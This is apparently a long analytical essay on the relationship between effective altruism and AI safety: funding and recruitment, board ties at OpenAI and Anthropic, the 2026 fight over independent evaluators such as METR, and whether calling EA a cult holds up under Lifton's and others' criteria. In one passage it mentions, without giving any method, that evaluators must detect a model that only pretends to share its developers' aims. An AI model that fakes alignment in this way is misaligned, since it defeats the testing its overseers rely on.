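Anyone surveying how many safety researchers belong to EA would need to ask both whether the movement brought them into the field and whether they consider themselves part of it now. Someone may have joined through a student group in 2016 and dropped the label after FTX collapsed. The result would also depend heavily on how respondents were recruited. A questionnaire on the EA Forum would greatly overstate the share of effective altruists. One sent to people who publish machine-learning papers, as AI Impacts' surveys were, would reach mostly people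 outside the movement and would miss safety staff who don't publish.

Insiders' impressions suggest that a large share of the people in AI safety come from EA. Some EA grantmakers and programme staff say that many of those keenest to work on AI safety have always come through the movement. One funder thinks these people are also better than others at starting new lines of research. The insiders know the field well, but they recruited and paid many of the people they are praising. Some of them add that newcomers no longer need EA to take up the subject, because concern about AI is now widespread.

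The movement's presence in Washington has annoyed people there for years. In January 2024 VentureBeat cited an anonymous biosecurity researcher who had told Politico that EA-linked funders were carrying out "an epic infiltration" of policy circles. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat that officials had been working on AI long before effective altruists "stumbled into" those circles, and that the department had invested heavily in AI safety. The head of AI research at the SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity specialists, said there were few conversations about EA there and that he was more worried about how employees use chatbots.

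How far AI safety depends on EA varies with how the field is defined. EA probably accounts for a large share of the people who work on the risks of loss of control and extinction, but a small share of everyone who tries to make AI systems secure and reliable.

### How the field produces its knowledge

AI safety may depend less on effective altruist money and recruits than on a common way of thinking. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that people interested in EA, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods for producing knowledge. The paper appeared in the same special issue of First Monday as Gebru and Torres's.

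Ahmed and colleagues analysed four kinds of activity: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that building a community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who wants to work on the ethics of AI. She joins a student society, reads *Superintelligence*, and finds forums where people debate the future of humanity. Then she takes a job building language models at a technology company, and in her spare time reads safety papers posted on the same forums. Eventually she realises that the community that shaped her main decisions also shapes what companies, journalists and governments think about AI.

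This could go wrong because no one has to persuade a person who began with different assumptions. A student reads on the forums which problems matter, and reads forecasts that time is short. Prizes and grants then pay for work on those problems, and the next student reads the resulting papers.

The study qualitatively describes places where members of the community meet, so it can show how they influence one another but not what proportion of AI safety researchers are members. A university researcher who works on unreliable image classifiers and never reads the forums would hardly appear in it. People in other fields, such as epidemiology, also share values and methods. This becomes a problem when outside criticism can't reach them. The Future Fund's contest, which Bates entered, is a mixed example, because the funder invited disagreement about the risk but also chose the question and offered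 the money.

Shazeda Ahmed is blunter in the podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*. The episode's summary describes a field sustained by its own "spiral of reproduced urgency", which comes largely from American hostility to China and the fear that China will build AGI first. This description fits people who want their side to win the race better than it fits those who want to stop the race.

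The field's distance from universities makes the problem worse. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community, and that in leaving academia's drawbacks behind they may have lost some of its strengths. One such strength is criticism from reviewers who don't already agree. But ordinary computer science has its own funders. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes a passage from the special issue saying that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what mainstream publications in the subject can print. A safety researcher who moved from an EA-funded institute to a company-funded laboratory might have less freedom to criticise AI companies.

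### OpenAI's former board and Anthropic

In November 2023 the directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. All the board members who did not work for OpenAI had connections to EA, according to VentureBeat, and the affair put the movement in headlines around the world. The board said Altman had not been candid with it. Any board might make that complaint, so the directors' connections don't prove that EA beliefs decided the matter.

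Anthropic's ties are closer and have lasted longer. Jason Matheny, who heads the RAND Corporation think tank and has longstanding links to EA, sat until the end of 2023 on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board. VentureBeat found that the company's security chief, Jason Clinton, also has close ties to the movement. Daniela Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Coefficient Giving.

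Dario Amodei has said that he is not part of EA, while Protos flatly calls him an effective altruist. They may be using different tests. Amodei knows best how he thinks of himself, and many people share some of EA's ideas without joining the movement. But his denial doesn't change who has invested in his company, who has helped govern it or whom his sister married. Those are the ties that matter to anyone asking whether an EA-linked evaluator can judge Anthropic fairly.

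A company doesn't need such ties to take precautions. Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, told VentureBeat that his top priority was to stop anyone from stealing the weights of the company's model, Claude (the weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned). Cohere, a competitor, also protects its weights, because a theft would hurt its business. Its co-founder Nick Frosst dismisses both EA and the idea that language models threaten humanity's existence. AI21 Labs keeps its weights secret too. Only Clinton, though, talks about terrorists and hostile states getting hold of the model.

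### Auditors or non-profits

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, naming METR as an example. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, replied on X the next day. He told Amodei and Altman to stop pretending that METR was independent when it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff" (reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026). He also told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

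Sacks later said on his podcast that professional auditors, rather than non-governmental organisations, should oversee AI. Other allies of Donald Trump in the technology industry wanted the largest American consulting firms to oversee it, according to World Journal's *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化*, a Chinese-language summary of a Washington Post report. By then, some of Trump's allies were also calling warnings about AI's dangers cultish.

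Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture five days after Sacks's post. The post probably did not frighten the company away from METR, since firms seldom arrange a billion-dollar partnership in five days, and Anthropic said at the same time that it was in talks with METR.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with four layers of oversight: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks those controls, an external "auditor or evaluator", and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*; Kumari, *US AI accord*). "Auditor or evaluator" could cover both Accenture and METR. The accord does not name a government-appointed auditor or set a single method of testing.

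Sacks had a point about METR. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it.

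Replacing METR with a large consultancy would solve only some of these problems. Accenture has plenty of staff, and its employees are presumably less likely to share flats with Anthropic's. But Anthropic pays it directly, an arrangement Anthropic says should be replaced in the long term by pooled or government funding. Accenture also has no more legal power over Anthropic than METR does. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Hinton, published a letter arguing that for an evaluator to be independent, AI companies should not own or govern it or have other significant business with it, and its pay should not depend on what it finds. These minimum conditions cover ownership and money but not friendship, so METR meets them, by its own account of its funding. A consultancy that also helped clients install an AI company's models would have trouble meeting the condition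 about other business.

Auditors themselves are uneasy. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors and sees a giant loophole in the accord. She runs a firm that sells such assessments, so stricter rules could bring her work but would also bind her. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that an audit market needs rules because careless auditors will otherwise undercut careful ones.

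Non-profits still have a role despite the pressure. On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported. They may publish their findings without the company's approval. Anthropic can remove only passages in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic also wants its evaluators to understand how a test can mislead, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Auditors are used to checking whether a company followed its own procedures, but understanding how tests mislead is a research problem that few people outside AI safety have studied.

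OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four specialist groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but said the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. For example, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

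The previous month OpenAI had dismissed three employees, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputed their account. If the two are right, insiders may now be afraid to talk to any evaluator, whether from a Berkeley non-profit or a global consultancy.

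METR's links to EA therefore did it some harm in autumn 2026, though less than its critics wanted. It had to defend its independence in public and gained a far richer competitor, but by the end of November it was working inside both leading companies.

### What the label does to public support

An experiment could test whether the EA label reduces support for AI safety. A pollster would describe the same proposal, such as compulsory testing of advanced models, to two randomly chosen groups and tell only one of them that effective altruists back it. Any sizeable difference in support would be the effect of the label. The test would be worth running on congressional staff as well as the public, because many voters have no opinion of EA.

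Ordinary polls measure concern about AI, but not how the link to EA affects it. thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* reports that in autumn 2026 the pollster David Shor found that 64 per cent of American voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and that large majorities of both parties wanted immediate government action. Attention to AI rose sharply in the same weeks as the attacks on EA, so the attacks clearly didn't stop it. But the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation were drawing attention to AI at the same time, and support might have risen further if the campaigners had had no link to the movement.

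The effective altruist label seems to matter most to people who work in technology and politics. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", the left-wing senator, while the left in Washington thinks "EAs are the devil". Transformer cites this remark and also quotes Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety. He says people everywhere else usually respond, "Who are you guys?"

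### Whether the two communities should part

Many people in AI safety would like the field to depend less on EA and more on everyone else. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) drew on interviews with 17 experts in the field between March 2023 and February 2024, which asked, among other things, what big mistakes the community had made. Transformer reports that the experts complained most about the community's overly theoretical arguments and its insularity. Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thought that the field relied too much on fundraising and back-room deals. He said that outsiders find it hard to know whether to trust people's stated motives when those motives lead to the same results as a deliberate pursuit of power. Daniel Filan of METR said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had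 gone wrong.

The interviewer spoke to only seventeen experts and asked them to name mistakes. But the experts had good reason to go easy on their own field, which makes the complaint more credible.

Alex McCoy, who recruits left-wing supporters for the advocacy group Humans First, wants AI safety advocates to join forces with people who are angry about jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centres. He argues that the AI industry will always have more money, so the cause needs allies who can bring votes. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group, so a campaign about that risk alone starts with very few supporters.

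The commentator Anton Leicht opposes building a popular movement. Demands that draw crowds, such as a halt to new data centres, may do little about the gravest risks, and he fears that existential risk would drop out of the legislation. He thinks the field's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy campaign could damage both. The Center for AI Safety ran into this kind of trouble when it hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to reach the public. It parted with him about two weeks later, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the work down.

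Leicht's worry applies to any mass movement, including one with no effective altruists in it. A research group could also cut its ties to EA without joining a mass movement, by finding other donors, publishing in ordinary machine-learning journals and hiring people who have never heard of EA. Changing the name is not enough. After Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, critics traced its money just as eagerly.

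A manager at 80,000 Hours, speaking for herself and not for the charity, has argued the opposite. She thinks getting AI right is a reason to keep teaching EA's ideas and inviting people into the movement. She argues that nobody yet knows which projects will help, so the work needs people who keep asking what would do the most good and change course when the answer changes. AI may also raise moral questions that common sense doesn't prepare people for, such as whether AI systems should have rights or whether it would be good for the United States to win the AI race. Because the field is full of money and hype, she thinks its members need a community that rewards them for doing what is right when something else pays better.

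She finds each alternative to EA lacking. The rationalists care more about thinking well than about doing good. Professional AI safety circles are better at concrete tasks, but she believes they spend less time on first principles or moral questions. A new movement devoted to AI might suit the purpose better than EA, but it would be slow to build and would probably fail. Other people in EA gave her argument mixed support. One doubted that teaching EA's concepts achieves much, because they seem to work only on people who already lean that way.

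She argues more convincingly that AI needs people who reason about morality than that those people should be effective altruists. Catholics, Kantians and human rights lawyers also reason about right and wrong, and some of them were thinking about dignity before EA existed. Her point about flexibility is stronger, since effective altruists did move into AI safety when it was unfashionable and had few established projects. But Bankman-Fried's fraud counts against the idea that the movement's moral aims protect its members from the temptations of money, and she acknowledges that EA is far from perfect.

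How much distance people should keep from EA may depend on their job. An evaluator who decides whether a company's model is safe to release needs the trust of people who dislike EA, so she has good reason to keep her distance from its donors and its social life. Someone working out what rights an AI system should have benefits from a willingness to follow strange arguments, and whether her friends are in EA matters much less.

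## What counts as a cult, and who uses the word

METR's critics in autumn 2026 pointed to its donors and friendships, but other critics of the movement just called it a cult. Bordelon (2023), in *How effective altruism, described by some as a cult*, had already reported for Politico that people increasingly described effective altruism that way. By November 2026 writers on the left and the right had applied the word to effective altruists, to people who warn about AI, and to Anthropic. Some accused the movement of controlling and exploiting its members. Others meant that it preaches the end of the world, or just that its members live oddly and have the wrong politics.

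### Lifton's definition

The strict sense of "cult" owes most to Robert Jay Lifton, an American psychiatrist. In the 1950s he interviewed Westerners whom the Chinese Communists had imprisoned and Chinese intellectuals who had fled to Hong Kong. They had been through "thought reform", a programme that used group study, criticism and forced confession to change people's beliefs. Lifton later recognised similar methods in some religious and political groups. His *Cult Formation* (1991) associates cults with a charismatic leader, thought reform and the exploitation of members.

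He describes these features more fully in a later preface to *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, his book on the Chinese programme. Members increasingly worship the leader instead of the group's principles. The group uses thought reform methods on them. The people at the top exploit recruits who joined out of idealism for money, labour or sex.

Lifton's eight criteria of thought reform are:

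- Milieu control: the group controls what members read and hear and whom they talk to.
- Mystical manipulation: leaders stage events that look spontaneous and present them as signs of a higher purpose.
- Demand for purity: the world divides into good and evil, and members must strive for a perfection they can't reach.
- Cult of confession: members must reveal their faults and private thoughts, which gives the group a hold over them.
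- Sacred science: the doctrine is the final truth, moral and scientific at once, so nobody may question it.
- Loading the language: stock phrases take the place of argument.
- Doctrine over person: when a member's experience contradicts the doctrine, she must reinterpret the experience.
- Dispensing of existence: the group decides whose lives count, and outsiders' lives may not.

The methods reinforce one another. Suppose a leader has predicted that the world will end in June, and in July a member begins to doubt him. She has no friends outside the group to ask. She is required to confess the doubt, and the demand for purity means it is treated as a fault in her. Other members have a stock phrase for people who lose faith, and they tell her that the world did end in June, in a sense she is not yet advanced enough to see. After a while she may stop noticing her doubts. *Thought-Reform System*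 (2024), a summary by the sociologist Janja Lalich, describes milieu control as extending even to a person's communication with herself.

None of the eight criteria is about how strange a group's beliefs are, so a group that expects the apocalypse might meet fewer of them than an ordinary business. But Lifton did link the risk to the kind of belief. In the passage reprinted as *Dr. Robert J. Lifton's Criteria for Thought Reform*, he writes that people can take any ideology toward thought reform, but are most likely to do so with the most sweeping and messianic ones. A movement that hopes to do the most good for everyone who will ever live has a sweeping ideology, which is a reason to look closely at how it treats its members but not evidence that it treats them badly.

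In the strict sense, then, a cult is a group that controls its members through unaccountable authority, coercive persuasion and exploitation.

### Why many sociologists avoid the word

Many sociologists of religion prefer the term "new religious movement" because "cult" implies that a group does harm, and they want to study the group to find out whether it does. Lifton conceded that "cult" had become somewhat pejorative, but kept it for groups with the three features he identified.

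The sociologists also distrusted the theory of brainwashing that usually came with the word "cult". Edward Hunter, a CIA agent who worked under cover as a journalist, introduced the term "brainwashing" in 1950, and a novel and film, *The Manchurian Candidate*, made it famous. When new religions began to attract young Americans and Europeans in the 1960s and 1970s, many parents believed their children had been brainwashed. Some hired "deprogrammers", who seized adult converts and held them until they gave up their faith, which was simply kidnapping if the converts had chosen their religion freely.

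Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, tested the brainwashing theory on the Unification Church, whose members newspapers called Moonies after its Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon. Critics thought the brainwashing took place at the Church's residential workshops for interested people. In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), Barker followed about a thousand people who had attended workshops in the London area in 1979. Around nine in ten did not join, and fewer than one in twenty were still full-time members two years later. Those who did not stay had heard the same lectures and met the same friendly members as those who did. If the workshops could overpower anyone's will, far more people should have joined.

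Barker's figures are strong evidence that the Church had no irresistible technique. They don't show that it treated its remaining members well, or that nobody pressed them unfairly. A method that works on one person in thirty can still seriously harm that person.

Experts from different professions tend to disagree about why people join such groups, according to Psychiatric Times. Most sociologists and scholars of religion say that people join because of what they think of the group. Many mental health professionals with little direct experience of cult members say that people join because the group meets their unconscious needs. Those who have worked with many members more often blame what the group does to them. The professions may disagree partly because they meet different people. Barker counted everyone who came to a workshop, including the hundreds who went home and forgot about it,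 whereas a therapist mostly meets people who stayed long enough to need help. Sociologists may therefore be right that most people can walk away, even if a therapist's patients could not.

### Checklists and demanding groups

*Understanding Cult Membership*, an essay on a San Diego State University website about the mass deaths at Jonestown, points out that researchers' definitions of a cult vary a lot and that socially accepted groups have some of the same features. One definition it cites, from the psychiatrist Marc Galanter, requires shared beliefs, cohesion, rules of behaviour and a charismatic leader, but many churches and election campaigns have all four.

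Army training matches much of Lifton's list. Instructors cut recruits off from their families, decide when they sleep, teach them a new vocabulary and punish the whole platoon for one person's mistake. They openly try to turn civilians into a different kind of person. Hospital residency, the training doctors do after medical school, also fits the list quite well. Young doctors work very long hours under a strict hierarchy, speak in jargon and must explain their errors in front of senior colleagues. Both can be miserable and sometimes abusive, but few people would call the army or a teaching hospital a cult.

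Even a good checklist can match mostly harmless groups. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 groups make heavy demands on their members and that 50 of them are abusive. The checklist picks out 45 of the 50, but also 190 of the other 950. Of the 235 groups that match, only 45 are abusive. A match therefore raises the chance of abuse from 5 per cent to about 19 per cent, which is useful to know, but the group is still probably harmless.

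Armies and hospitals differ from cults mainly in accountability. Officers answer to courts and elected governments, and recruits know roughly what they are signing up for and when it will end. Freedom to leave is a less reliable test, since a soldier who deserts may go to prison, while members of some abusive groups could leave but can't bring themselves to. "High-demand group" is a useful name for any group that asks its members for a lot of time, money or loyalty, whether or not it harms them.

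Ozy Brennan, the rationalist writer who answered Torres on TESCREAL, tries to distinguish demanding groups from abusive ones in *The structure of ideological abuse*. The post draws on a book about abuse in Catholic religious life by Dysmas de Lassus, a Carthusian monk. De Lassus separates the external forum, which covers public matters such as jobs, donations and marriage, from the internal forum, which covers thoughts, feelings and conscience. A group may do harm in the external forum, for instance by telling a member to give away more than she can afford. She can refuse as long as she trusts her own judgement, and de Lassus defines abuse as taking that judgement away from her.

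A group can try to change its members and still be healthy. Monks enter a monastery hoping to love God and their neighbours more, and introductory courses in effective altruism are meant to make people more ambitious and care about strangers. Brennan therefore looks at how a group changes people. It is a good sign if members can disagree about most things and know in advance which opinions will get them into trouble, and if the same rules apply to popular and unpopular people. Brennan considers it a bad sign if members can't argue about methods, such as whether vaccinations are more cost-effective than malaria nets or whether anyone should work for a leading AI company.

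Secrecy about what the group teaches is another bad sign, because people can't consent to rules they haven't seen. De Lassus tells of a nun who asked why her community hid its rule and was told it was too sublime for beginners. Brennan also objects when a group pressures people to share private thoughts or finds fault with every alternative to itself. Leaving should also be easy. People who quit a job at an EA organisation should be able to stay in their EA group house, and those who move out of the house should still be welcome at dinner.

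Brennan disagrees with Lifton about leaders. In many abusive groups, everyone bends to the wishes of one person, whom de Lassus calls the linchpin, but the linchpin may have no official position. She may be the person who takes the minutes, or a popular writer whose readers think they agree with her only because of her arguments. Some groups have no linchpin because the members police one another. So the lack of a leader isn't enough to rule out abuse in a movement.

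Brennan has freelanced for the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and other EA organisations, which is a reason to be careful with any verdict Brennan gives on the movement. Brennan states that none of these organisations saw the post. The criteria are safer to use because most of them come from a monk who was concerned about convents.

### Torres's accusation

Émile Torres makes the most serious attempt to apply the word in something like its strict sense. In December 2025, Torres published a long essay, *Effective Altruism Is a Dangerous Cult — Here's Why*, which set out to examine in depth how the movement works as a cult. In September 2026, as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, Torres repeated the charge in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*.

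The September essay's main counts concern leaders and money:

- William MacAskill became Sam Bankman-Fried's moral adviser in 2012 and persuaded him to "earn to give", which can mean working for a firm one considers immoral in order to donate more.
- MacAskill and others spread a false story that Bankman-Fried lived modestly, when he flew on private jets and lived in a $35 million penthouse.
- MacAskill boasted of giving away half his income while promoting a book with a publicity budget of up to $10 million, a figure Torres attributes to a whistleblower at a publicity firm.
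- Effective Ventures, the umbrella organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, quietly bought a manor house near Oxford for about $18.5 million, and most members learned of it only after Torres posted about it.

Torres compares the movement's leaders to television preachers who live in mansions. If the accusations are accurate, they show hypocrisy and perhaps dishonesty, and they resemble de Lassus's description of leaders who stand above the rules everyone else follows. They are less relevant to Lifton's second feature, because a leader can lie about his friend's penthouse without controlling what anyone thinks. None of the four accusations describes a member who could not disagree or leave.

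Torres also uses the word in a looser sense. The subtitle of Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres's account of two years as a critic, calls its target an "apocalypse cult". Elsewhere Torres describes the TESCREAL ideas as a secular religion in which people build their own heaven, a phrase Brennan quotes. This claim is about what people believe and could be true of a group that treats its members kindly.

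Torres has a stake in the matter, partly as a former believer who spent roughly a decade on research promoting longtermism. Torres also depends on paying newsletter subscribers, and in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026) mentions founding an "anti-TESCREAL institute" and invites readers to help fund it. Torres held these opinions years before the institute existed, so the money probably doesn't explain them, though it does give Torres less reason to soften them.

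### Cult as apocalyptic faith

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used the word "cult" for a kind of belief. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he wrote that concern about AI risk had developed into a cult. He wrote that California has produced thousands of cults, most of them harmless and a few deadly. He argued that this one belongs to the tradition of millenarianism, the expectation that a great upheaval will soon end the present order. He thought this explained why some people who warn about AI sound so extreme. In his view, they have worked themselves into a frenzy and have no secret knowledge.

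Like believers in a religious prophecy, some people who worry about AI expect either destruction or paradise within their lifetimes, and a few have rearranged their lives accordingly. But a prediction can resemble a prophecy and still be correct. In the 1950s, people had good reasons to warn that a nuclear war might suddenly end civilisation. The argument is also an odd one for Andreessen to make, because he promises in his own essay that a new technology will save the world.

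Andreessen's firm invests heavily in AI companies, which would lose money if governments slowed the technology down. But he would presumably have invested in AI anyway if he sincerely thinks it will save the world, so his investments don't tell us whether he is sincere.

Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, makes a more careful comparison. In August 2025 The New York Times quoted him in an article on the rationalists and their gatherings at Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. He argued that cultish and fundamentalist religions often get people to set aside their common sense about present problems and concentrate on a fantastical future. Unlike Andreessen, he was describing an effect on people's judgement, which could be checked, for example by asking whether people who join the movement give less to malaria charities than they did before.

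Epstein's description depends on the word "fantastical", though. A climate scientist also asks people to accept inconvenience now for the sake of a future they can't see, and nobody calls that cultish if the forecast is sound. The two sides disagree about whether the forecasts about AI are sound. Epstein has a professional interest in the comparison, since his book *Tech Agnostic* (2024) argues that technology has become a powerful religion, but nothing suggests that he gains from looser regulation of AI.

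The New Republic, a left-wing American magazine, made a similar complaint in October 2026. It criticised the movement's "totalizing" morality, under which there is one correct way to live and people who don't follow it are wrong. It also claimed that Eliezer Yudkowsky sees himself as a messiah, citing a tweet in which Scott Alexander compared him to Jesus and Yudkowsky replied with an imaginary conversation between the two of them. The reply could be vanity or a joke, and it is thin evidence either way. The criticism of the movement's morality is stronger, because an ethic that applies to every dollar and every hour can give the group an opinion about every part of a person's life, which is close to what Lifton meant by totalism. But the magazine acknowledges that many members hold the ethic with some humility.

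Some writers use "cult" even more loosely. The New Atlantis' *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* recounts stories of group houses, castles, sexual harassment and polyamory, and concludes that it is hard not to think of a cult. The harassment would matter under Lifton's third heading if leaders allowed or excused it, but polyamory between consenting adults would not. Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism*, a hostile newsletter article of September 2026, calls the movement "a secular cult" and mentions its followers' prophecies, hubris and sense of moral superiority, but many ordinary political parties have members like that too.

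### The accusations of autumn 2026

The New York Post, a conservative tabloid, was calling effective altruism cult-like before the quarrel over AI began. According to a blog's copy of the story, *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists* (2026), the Post claimed in May 2026 that the movement had "embedded" more than 80 journalists in large newsrooms. The story also accused Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, of using his column to seek donations "to the cult". The later attacks therefore drew on an idea the Post's readers already knew.

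Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. DataRepublican, in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material*, puts Coxon's post on X at 170 million views. Prominent Democrats, AI executives and safety campaigners quoted it almost immediately, which made right-wing commentators suspect a campaign. Within days they had settled on effective altruism as the name for whoever was behind it. Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September, calling for slower development, gave them a much more powerful target than a departing researcher.

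Two days later, Shyam Sankar published the most developed attack, *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026), in The Free Press, an American news site. He compared effective altruists to Lenin's vanguard, a small group of revolutionaries who claimed that understanding history better than everyone else gave them the right to command. He described a network of institutions and fortunes whose members disagree about the future but agree that "you should not be in control of it". Sarah Yáñez-Richards of the Spanish news agency EFE quotes a post on X that month in which he wrote that the old vanguard claimed to know the inevitable course of history, while the new one claims to know the probabilities.

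Sankar's complaint is about who should govern a technology, and it does not depend on whether effective altruists mistreat one another. It has some force, because nobody elected the non-profits that evaluate AI models or the donors who pay them, though nobody elected the executives building the technology either. But the employees who signed the open letter in July asked an elected government to act, unlike Lenin's party, which seized power. Sankar is an ally of Trump and chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells AI software to the American military. His company could lose business if AI development slowed.

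Trump denied the danger altogether, telling Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, on 14 September that "the whole thing is a hoax." Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported the next day that the Defense Department had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. David Sacks had described organisations with ties to the movement as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The administration said it objected because the movement's view of AI safety would let China overtake the United States.

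The New York Post returned to the subject on 15 September with an article on METR, *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists*. Barrabi (2026) called METR's people woke elitists who believe in open borders, traced the group to leading figures in effective altruism, and recalled that Bankman-Fried had been one of Anthropic's biggest early investors. The Post soon followed with a story about the love life of Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Mother Jones pointed out that the story barely discussed his work. The magazine is left-wing and critical of the administration, but readers can check this point against the Post's story.

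Gold (2026) reported on 17 September, in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's under secretary for research and engineering, came closest among officials to calling the movement a cult when he spoke on Fox News of "extinction, death-cult-like philosophies". He also described the warnings about AI as a coordinated campaign to frighten people into decisions that would benefit established companies.

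Michael's accusations of a death cult and a campaign for commercial advantage don't fit together easily, because cult members believe what they preach and people seeking commercial advantage don't have to. Believers and profiteers can work together, as Andreessen argued in 2023, but anyone making that charge has to say who is which. Michael's department also had a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for certain purposes.

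Sacks has a more personal interest. The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out*, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reported that he had helped write the government's rules for AI while keeping financial ties to a venture capital firm with large stakes in the field. The article also reported that Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, were so worried about the lack of safeguards that they had held almost daily meetings for months. So the officials who mocked the fear of AI did not speak for everyone in the White House.

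### The memo

In the week of 21 September, a memo about effective altruism began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it for Axios and reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that it was meant to portray the movement as a fringe, cultish collective out of touch with ordinary Americans. They don't name the memo's author, a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House.

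The memo said that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans. It named Dario Amodei as one of the people who had built the movement's network. Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", it also named his sister Daniela, whose husband once led a philanthropy that funds AI safety. It brought up abortion, veganism, rights for digital minds and Bankman-Fried, but did not connect any of these directly to Dario Amodei.

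Most of this concerns whom the movement wants to help. Impartial concern for strangers is one of its commitments, and a nationalist can reasonably object to it. But valuing foreigners as highly as citizens, as a missionary order that sends all its money abroad also does, doesn't show that a group controls its members.

Other journalists made the document sound more official and more direct than Curi and Caputo had. Yáñez-Richards attributed the words "globalist" and "cultish" to the memo, but in the Axios article, "globalist" came from an anonymous source close to the administration, and "cultish" was the reporters' own summary. In November, AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) called the document "a White House memo".

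Curi and Caputo write that Trump's allies stood to gain from opposing Amodei because midterm elections were approaching and his politics and focus on safety made him an easy opponent. White House officials had earlier advised against a meeting because, as one senior official told Axios, "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. Hostility also came from a Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company and told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists believe is crazy and dangerous.

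After Anthropic's stock market flotation in November, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, headline writers began calling the company itself cultish or a cult. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, an opinion piece on the conservative site The Blaze, accuses Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of AI with frightening stories to win rules that would hurt its competitors. d'Ancona (2026), writing from outside Trump's camp in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, for the British weekly The New World, complains that Anthropic makes pious claims about averting an AI apocalypse while its flotation and the pace of the technology bring one closer.

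### The replies

Anthropic's leaders mostly answered by distancing themselves from the movement. Daniela Amodei had told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism", and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps shape the character of the company's model, called it "not a theme of the organization". These denials of membership leave open whether the movement is a cult. They were also convenient for a company about to sell shares, since political attacks make investors nervous.

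Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", and that it could explain itself better. He wanted to use the attention to open up instead of retreating. He also denied that effective altruism is the same as AI safety. He said AI gets the most emphasis at present, but global health and development has received much more money for many years.

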